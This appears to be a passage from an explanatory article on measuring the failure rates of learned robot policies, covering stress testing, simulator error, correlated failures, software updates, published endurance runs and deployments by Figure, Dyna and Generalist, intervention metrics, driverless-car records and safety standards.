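*Adaptive stress testing* searches a simulator for the most likely way a system could fail. Researchers first developed it for aircraft collision avoidance. A learning program controls disturbances such as sensor noise, slips and pushes. It receives a reward when the robot fails and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance, usually the negative logarithm of its probability. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program gets the highest total reward for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

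For example, a robot might drop a pan after a violent push that happens once in a million runs, or after three small slips that each have a probability of one in 20. The three slips together have a probability of one in 8,000, so the program would favor them. An engineer would probably learn more from the slips too, since almost any robot would drop a pan after a violent push.

The search finds a failure that engineers can study and fix, but it doesn't measure how often the robot fails. Thousands of other sequences might also make the robot drop the pan, and the search doesn't add up their probabilities. The share of searches that end in failure also overstates the failure rate, for the same reason that red teaming does. Dietrich and colleagues note that methods built to find individual failures usually explore only a limited part of the conditions that cause them.

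A search for failures can still help estimate how often they occur. If it finds that small slips are dangerous, the tester can use importance sampling, which simulates those slips more often than they really happen and reweights the results to correct for this. This requires new runs unless the software recorded the probability of choosing each disturbance during the search.

### Missing hazards and wrong frequencies

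A hazard missing from the test may cause more failures than the one the tester studied. Suppose the robot in the wet-glass example also fails half the time when a pet is in the room, which happens in 0.5% of its work. This adds about 0.25 percentage points to the failure rate, more than doubling it. The 500 trials outside the known hazard have about a 71% chance of including at least one such failure if they are a random sample of real use, but no chance if the tester stages them in a laboratory without pets.

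Misjudging a hazard's frequency also distorts the estimate. If wet glasses make up 3% of the work instead of 1%, the failure rate is about 0.61% instead of 0.21%. Measuring a frequency of 1% with a relative error of 10% requires records of about 10,000 jobs, though photographs may be enough for these records.

### Rare errors in a simulator

Simulators make it possible to run enough tests to see rare failures, but small simulator errors, such as invented events in generated video, can produce false failures that outnumber the real ones. If a real robot fails once in 10,000 runs and the simulator adds one false failure per 1,000, the simulated failure rate will be about 11 times the real one. A simulator that leaves out the cause of the real failures may show none of them.

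In the Go2 tests, a contact force above 80 newtons on the robot's body or thighs counted as a failure, so a modest error in the simulated forces could move many runs across the threshold. The estimate of 3.58 failures in 10,000 applies to the simulated robot, and real trials are unlikely to correct it because a hundred real runs would almost certainly include no failures.

### Failures that come together

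Like ordinary confidence intervals, the rule of three is misleading when a test reuses a few objects. If a robot either always succeeds or always fails with a given object, thirty trials without a failure on each of ten objects give an upper bound of 26% on the share of other objects it can't handle. The rule of three, applied to all 300 trials, gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate.

Failures can also cluster in time, for instance when a camera slips out of place and every later attempt fails. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to such cases. When an assessor doubts that the tests are independent, consecutive failures increase the further testing needed to support a claim.

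Correlation matters even more when a safety argument relies on a backup. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 attempts, and a separate monitor misses one dangerous movement in 1,000. If the two errors are independent, a dangerous movement gets through once in a million attempts. But if the conditions that cause the policy's error also make the monitor fail 5% of the time, a dangerous movement gets through once in 20,000 attempts, 50 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini give a general reason to expect correlated errors. When one system fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another system is more likely to fail on it too. Butler and Finelli add that nobody can establish independence at such low rates by experiment, because doing so would take the same impractical amount of testing.

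### What an update does to the evidence

All of these methods estimate the failure rate of one version of a robot's software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much harm it might do. The only way they see to gain high confidence in the fix is to run the changed system for a long time without a failure.

This applies strongly to learned policies, because further training can change a robot's behavior in situations unrelated to the fault. In the Go2 tests, the improved policy succeeded in 681 runs where the original had failed, but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded. The software selected risky terrain for these tests, so the numbers don't represent ordinary use.

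A company that restarts its count after every update can never show a very low failure rate. If one robot makes 5,000 attempts between updates without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 0.06%. A hundred robots running the same version could lower this bound to 0.0006%, but only if their failures were independent, which they probably aren't because the robots all share the same policy.

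Testers often don't need to discard all the old evidence, though. Suppose a tester is 95% sure that the old version fails less than 0.1% of the time, and 90% sure that an update hasn't made it worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 15%, so the tester can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the same limit. Salako and Muhammad cite recent work that combines evidence from before and after a change in a more refined way. The tester still needs a good reason to believe that the update did no harm. Repeating the old tests provides some evidence, particularly if they include the hazards that caused earlier failures.

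Companies can also limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe research on self-driving cars in which a small fleet operates first, and its safe driving is used to predict safety for a limited period ahead. The period has to be limited because the chance of a failure grows with its length. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a new version has run for 1,000 hours without failure and there is no other evidence, it has a 91% chance of running another 100 hours without failure, but only a 9% chance of running another 10,000.

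## Endurance runs and commercial deployments

A robot that repeats a task for days, or does paid work for months, makes far more attempts than most laboratories can afford to test. Long runs can also reveal problems that trials with fresh starts miss, such as a joint that overheats or a mess that builds up. But the robot's maker usually counts the failures and decides which counts to publish. The best-known cases differ widely in what the companies have released:

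| Case | Exposure | Failures | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, package video, 2025 | 1 hour | No tally | None, according to Figure |
| Figure, package livestream, May 2026 | 200 hours, nearly 250,000 packages | No hardware failures; other errors not counted | None, according to Figure |
| Dyna Robotics, napkins, 2025 | 24 hours, over 850 napkins | 0.6% | None |
| Dyna Robotics, towels | 3 months, over 200,000 towels | 1% rejected | Not given |
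| Generalist, GEN-1, April 2026 | Runs of 86 to over 1,800 repetitions | 1% on average; no trial count | None in the long runs |
| Figure at BMW, 2025 | Over 1,250 hours, 90,000 parts | Not given | Not given |

### Figure's packages

In the hour-long video, one of Figure's humanoids moves packages between conveyor belts, turning each one so a scanner below can read its barcode. Rivière and Denain put its reliability at over 95%. According to Figure's *Scaling Helix*, however, the 95% is the share of packages whose labels the robot turned the right way in the company's controlled evaluations. The most accurate version reached 94.4% at 4.31 seconds per package. A larger version took only 4.05 seconds, but Figure said only that its accuracy stayed above 92%.

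At the faster speed, the robot would handle about 890 packages an hour. With a 95% success rate, about 44 would face the wrong way, and with a 92% rate, about 71 would. Rivière and Denain saw the robot occasionally struggle and then recover, so these errors wouldn't necessarily stop the line, but a warehouse would still have to deal with the unread barcodes.

In May 2026, Figure livestreamed its newer robots doing the same kind of work at its San Jose headquarters. The company planned to stop after eight hours but kept going, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. Human Progress' *Humanoid robots process 250k packages without failure* reports a final total of nearly 250,000 packages in 200 hours, with no hardware failures.

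The robots took turns. If one was always working, the 95% upper bound on the hardware failure rate is about one per 67 hours. That is useful evidence about motors and joints, but a robot with working hardware can still put a package down the wrong way. If this happened with 1% of packages, the robots would have put down about 2,500 the wrong way in a run with no hardware failures.

Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, claimed "zero failures" after its robots had handled more than 30,000 packages. But an outside expert saw barcodes facing the wrong way and a package knocked off the line, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. Adcock and the expert evidently counted different things as failures. Figure said nobody was controlling the robots remotely, but Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot demonstrates 8-hour warehouse shift*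 notes that the company didn't disclose the error rate, the level of supervision or whether the robots had help off camera.

Even hardware faults are hard to count from the footage. According to Benzinga's *Live Streaming Robots*, a robot that breaks is supposed to walk to maintenance and request a replacement. Without the company's logs, viewers who see one robot relieve another can't tell whether the first had a fault or just a low battery.

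### Dyna's napkins and towels

Dyna Robotics published a success rate and an approximate count for its napkin-folding run, so readers can calculate a confidence interval. Pierce (2025) reports in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* that two robot arms folded more than 850 cloth napkins in 24 hours, with a success rate of 99.4%. The arms took each napkin from a stack, folded it four times and put it in a bin. Earlier reports, including SiliconANGLE's *Dyna Robotics debuts DYNA-1 foundation model powering robots* (2025), gave the total as more than 700.

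A success rate of 99.4% means about five failures in 850 attempts, and the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is 0.3% to 1.4%. If there were 700 attempts, four failures give an interval of 0.2% to 1.5%, so the discrepancy in the number of attempts barely changes the interval.

A long run is also much harder to fake by choosing the best take. If a robot's true failure rate were 2%, fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs of 850 independent attempts would have five or fewer failures. Even if Dyna had filmed ten such runs and published the best, luck would be unlikely to explain the result.

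Favorable conditions are a better explanation for the result of Dyna's 24-hour run. The confidence interval treats the attempts as independent, but they all came from one pair of arms in one 24-hour period. It doesn't account for other fabrics, tables or robots, or for days when Dyna didn't publish a result. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that the model had needed frequent human help before it could run for 24 hours, so the published run shows what the system could do once it worked well.

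Nobody intervened during the 24-hour run, but because the run was so short, the 95% upper bound on the intervention rate is still one every eight hours. A laundry might therefore have to send somebody to the robot once a shift.

Dyna's commercial work provides far more exposure. Rivière and Denain report that its robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% passing a quality check. With about 2,000 rejected towels, the sampling error is negligible. heise reports that Dyna's robots run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels, laundries and other businesses. Estimating a new customer's failure rate from the 99% would require knowing who inspected the towels, how often staff helped, and how much results varied among the ten clients.

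Later results from Dyna Robotics (2026) show how much a robot's measured reliability depends on how its work is inspected. The company compared its original model, DYNA-1, with a new one, DYNA-2. Both had a task success rate of 99.9%, but DYNA-2 met the customer's quality standard 1.55 times as often. Since DYNA-2 can't have met the standard more than 100% of the time, DYNA-1 can't have met it more than about 65% of the time. At least a third of DYNA-1's work was therefore unacceptable to the customer.

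In a deployment where neither model had site-specific training, 87% of DYNA-2's work and 46% of DYNA-1's met the customer's quality standard. DYNA-1's 99% acceptance rate for towels may therefore be a poor guide to its performance in another laundry. Dyna didn't report how many items these percentages are based on, but DYNA-1's 54% failure rate is too high to dismiss as a result of how the customer defined failure.

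### GEN-1's long runs

Generalist AI announced GEN-1, a general-purpose model for robots, in April 2026. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) gives its average success rate as 99% on tasks where the company's earlier model, GEN-0, reached 64% and models without pretraining reached 19%. Each of these results required about an hour of robot data. Cutting the failure rate from 36% to 1% would be a large improvement, but without the number of trials, nobody outside the company can calculate a confidence interval for either figure.

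Generalist also released long runs of six tasks. GEN-1 folded T-shirts 86 times in a row, packed phones over 100 times, folded boxes and serviced robot vacuums over 200 times each, and packed blocks over 1,800 times. It also sorted car parts into kits for more than an hour. If every repetition succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3.4% for the T-shirts and about 0.17% for the blocks.

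The blocks must be much easier than the average task, because a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would pack 1,800 in a row only once in about 70 million tries. The 99% average therefore probably combines tasks with quite different failure rates, and the block result is weak evidence that the robot can fold T-shirts reliably.

These bounds also assume that the company didn't pick the best streak from a longer record. A robot that fails 3% of the time will, after an average of about 420 attempts, produce 86 successes in a row. Generalist acknowledged that GEN-1 can't solve every task and that some tasks would need a success rate above 99% to be useful.

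### Robots in factories and warehouses

At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, two Figure robots loaded sheet-metal parts onto a fixture, and a conventional industrial robot then welded them, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three unusually clear targets for the pilot: loading within 37 seconds of an 84-second cycle, correct placement of all three parts in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and no pauses or resets by a person. Figure published how much work the robots did, but not whether they met the targets.

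The totals could reflect very different levels of reliability. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles. If the robots just met the placement target, about 300 of those cycles had at least one misplaced part. The 1,250 hours of operation equal 125 ten-hour shifts, so one intervention per shift would have meant about 125 interventions.

The totals also imply 150 seconds of operation per cycle, well above the 84 seconds allowed. The robots may have spent much of that time waiting for the production line, so this doesn't prove that they were slow. Figure reported that the forearm was the part that failed most often, and it redesigned the wrist electronics for its next robot.

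In November 2025, Agility Robotics announced that its humanoid, Digit, had moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. That is good evidence of sustained use, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of dropped totes and calls for help.

Amazon's Vulcan is a robot arm that picks items from storage shelves and stows them in compartments. Rivière and Denain found that it works at close to human speed, in an area without people, and calls for help with items it can't handle. From interviews with roboticists, they estimate that warehouse robots of this kind are over 99% reliable, "possibly 99.9%". A robot that handles 5,000 items a day would fail 50 times a day at 99% reliability and five times at 99.9%.

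### Which tasks had reached paid work

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain classified 14 tasks by how close autonomous robots were to doing them commercially:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In production | Picking varied warehouse items, underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployments | Delivering food, transporting a person through a building |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
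| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |

Navigation was ahead because it tolerates small errors. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. Warehouse picking was ahead because companies can design the surroundings to suit the robot.

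The classification is a good guide to where businesses were using robots, but a weaker guide to how often the robots failed. Rivière and Denain found no official reliability figures for underwater vehicles, so they inferred a success rate well above 99% from years of commercial use. They reasoned similarly about robots in hospitals and airports. But a customer might keep using an unreliable robot if staff can rescue it cheaply. For example, Loki Robotics had run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but many unusual situations required teleoperation.

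Results from later in 2026 strengthen the evidence for package sorting and laundry, but the evidence from homes is still weak. The best count comes from Figure's 30-home test, in which robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), which also describes the evaluation as blind.

腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, with no partial credit. Figure used one fixed version of the policy for each task and checked that the test objects hadn't appeared in that task's training data. The robots had already learned the same three chores elsewhere, so the test measured how they performed in new homes with new objects, not on new chores.

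Treating the trials as independent gives a 95% interval of 52% to 61% for the success rate. But the homes averaged 14 trials each, and with a correlation of 0.1 between trials in the same home, the interval widens to about 49% to 63%. Both intervals apply only to the chores tested. Figure also rented the homes and set out the toys and towels, so the trials weren't a sample of the work residents would have requested.

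Customer-owned robots could eventually provide such a sample. 1X has scheduled the first American deliveries of its NEO humanoid for 2026, but *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) treats this as a company plan, not evidence of widespread use in homes. If 1X publishes a completion rate, buyers will need to know how many chores involved its remote staff.

### Mean time between interventions

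Companies often summarize human help as the mean time between interventions, which is the total operating time T divided by the number of interventions I:

mean time between interventions = T / I

Suppose a warehouse robot works an eight-hour shift. Someone presses the emergency stop once, and workers visit the robot four times to free a jam or pick up a fallen item. Remote operators take control ten times and give brief advice, such as where to grip a parcel, another 45 times. The mean depends on which of these events the company counts:

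| Events counted | Interventions | Mean time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stops only | 1 | 8 hours |
| Stops and visits | 5 | 96 minutes |
| Stops, visits and remote control | 15 | 32 minutes |
| All of these and remote advice | 60 | 8 minutes |

The operating time is open to interpretation too. If the robot spent two of the eight hours waiting for help, a company that left out the waiting would report 24 minutes between interventions instead of 32, for the same 15 interventions. Averaging can change the result even more. If one shift has one intervention and the next has 15, the robot averages one hour between interventions over the 16 hours. But averaging the two shifts' separate figures, 8 hours for the first and 32 minutes for the second, gives more than four hours.

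Remote advice is common in warehouses. Vision Systems Design's *AI-Driven Robots Handle High-Speed Logistics Sorting and Depalletizing* describes a system from Plus One Robotics in which the software sends a request to a person when it can't solve a problem, and typically gets an answer in seconds. The system handles up to 1,000 parcels per hour. At that rate, if 1% of parcels needed help, a person would get a request every six minutes. This may still be good value, because one person could answer requests from many robots.

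The length of each intervention therefore matters as much as the number of interventions. In the example above, 45 pieces of advice at five seconds each take less than four minutes in total, while freeing a single jam might take half an hour. Ando recommends reporting the number of interventions, the time people spend on teleoperation, and the effort needed to understand and fix each problem.

Operators sometimes intervene when the robot would have succeeded on its own. Suppose remote operators take over in 10 of 1,000 tasks, and all 1,000 are completed. Without the operators, the robot might have failed in none of those 10 tasks or in all of them, so its unaided failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 1%. A company could narrow this range by letting the robot continue unaided in a random sample of cases where a failure would do no harm. Some failures happen without an intervention. A robot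 that puts the wrong item in a box without detecting the mistake won't alert an operator, and nobody may notice until the customer opens the box.

Companies can also improve a robot's measured reliability by giving it easier work. When Amazon introduced Vulcan in May 2025, it said the robot could handle about 75% of the kinds of items in its warehouses. Suppose a similar robot fails on 0.5% of items of those kinds and would fail on 20% of the others. If those kinds make up 75% of the items handled, the robot's failure rate would be 0.5% when people handle the others, but about 5.4% when it handles everything. Sending difficult items to people is sensible, but the lower rate applies only to warehouses that do the same.

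The site may need changes as well. Salvador reports that BMW installed extra safety barriers and partitions for its pilot and improved the factory's 5G coverage. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes from containers, works autonomously once it is in position, but an employee has to bring it there. The published results of such deployments are for robots in modified surroundings, and households are unlikely to make changes such as putting up partitions.

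The largest distortion may come from sites that stop using the robot. Suppose a company starts at 20 sites and runs its robot for 100 hours a month at each. At ten of them, someone has to intervene once every ten hours. At the other ten, someone has to intervene every hour, and those customers cancel after the first month:

| Period counted | Hours | Interventions | Mean time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
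| First month, 20 sites | 2,000 | 1,100 | 1.8 hours |
| Whole year, all sites | 13,000 | 2,200 | 5.9 hours |
| Last month, 10 remaining sites | 1,000 | 100 | 10 hours |

The company could truthfully report that the time between interventions had risen more than fivefold, even though the robot never improved. A new customer whose site resembles the original 20 would still have an even chance of needing to intervene every hour. To avoid this error, the company would have to report results for every site where it started, including the ones it left.

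Ando proposes a standard card on which developers would list the number and type of interventions, the setup effort, and the conditions in which the robot isn't meant to work. They would write "not measured" for anything they hadn't measured. He also wants the counts to come from time-stamped robot logs wherever possible, because people's later descriptions of an incident are less reliable.

### The record of driverless cars

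Driverless taxis have a much more complete safety record than general-purpose robots. Waymo, the largest American operator, publishes the number of miles its cars travel without a human driver. It compared the number of crashes over 56.7 million of these miles, up to January 2025, with the number expected from human drivers in the same cities. Its cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

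Waymo made the comparison itself, but outsiders can check much of it because it uses well-defined outcomes, such as airbag deployments and serious injuries. Police record serious injuries whether or not the company considers its car responsible. The human baseline is less certain for minor crashes because many drivers never report them.

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has also required companies to report many crashes involving automated driving systems. In October 2023, a car operated by Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise left the dragging out of its initial reports to the agency and later paid a $1.5 million penalty. The federal crash reports don't include each fleet's mileage, so calculating a crash rate requires another source, such as the company's own figures.

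Human help complicates even this record, a problem robot makers should recognize. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each "disengagement", when the system or a safety driver ended autonomous driving because of a fault or for safety. Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement, although the companies drove on different roads and used different criteria for which events to include. Crash statistics for driverless taxis also leave out requests for advice from remote employees, so they measure the combined safety of the cars and the people who support them.

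Factories could copy most of this system. They already know how many hours a robot works and how many parts it handles, and they could count misplaced parts for people and robots at the same station. They could also compare injuries, since many countries publish workplace injury rates for people. As with cars, though, deaths are too rare to measure with a small fleet.

Reliability is harder to measure in homes because an hour of chores, which could involve folding socks or carrying boiling water, is less uniform than a mile of driving. There is also no good human baseline, since nobody keeps national records of minor mishaps such as broken plates. A company could still define a few serious events that don't depend on the chore, such as hitting a person, falling over, starting a fire or leaving a tap running, and publish how many occur per 1,000 hours. It would have to collect the data inside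 people's homes, and Salvador points out that buyers need to know what the robot records and how the company uses it.

### Safety standards and incident reports

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, requires manufacturers and installers to identify hazards and reduce the risk, for example with guards, speed limits and emergency stops. It also specifies how reliable these safety functions must be. A common requirement, performance level d, allows a safety function to fail dangerously once every one million to ten million hours.

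Engineers calculate such a low rate from the circuit design and the known failure rates of the components, so nobody has to run the robot for millions of hours. No similar calculation exists for a neural network with millions or billions of learned parameters. The requirement also applies only to the safety function. ISO 10218 doesn't require a measured failure rate for a learned policy, so a robot could comply and still drop one parcel in five, as long as the dropped parcels didn't endanger anyone.

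Cutting the power stops an ordinary robot arm, but it can make a two-legged humanoid fall on somebody. The draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers whether industrial robots that have to balance actively are safe to be near, not how often their policies finish a task.

Ando considers the existing standards a good foundation for mechanical and functional safety but insufficient for robots run by large learned models. Those robots may receive an instruction that is safe at one site and dangerous at another. A manipulator might, for example, be able to pick up an object but not recognize that it is prohibited. Changing the model, the map or even the wording of a prompt can also make earlier safety evidence out of date.

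Ando compares the problem to driving, where companies define the roads, weather and other conditions in which a car may operate. For robots, he would add the site's working routines, its network and the limits of the policy's understanding. A delivery robot inside its mapped area could then still be outside its permitted conditions if the elevators were overloaded. He argues that a robot should detect this and hand over to a person or stop safely, and that testers should measure how quickly it does so.

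Existing incident-reporting rules cover the worst outcomes. American employers must report a death at work to the government within eight hours, and a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. Manufacturers of household products must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard. These rules apply to accidents with robots, but not to the far more common failures that hurt nobody.

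Public databases of AI incidents can't fill this gap. OECD's *AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses* (2026), a database entry on Figure's livestream, was recorded because of possible job losses. It mentions that the robots sometimes paused for errors but gives no count of the pauses. American reporting rules for workplaces and household products also don't require companies to state how many hours their robots worked. Regulators might therefore learn that a robot had injured someone without knowing whether this happens once in a thousand hours or once in a million.
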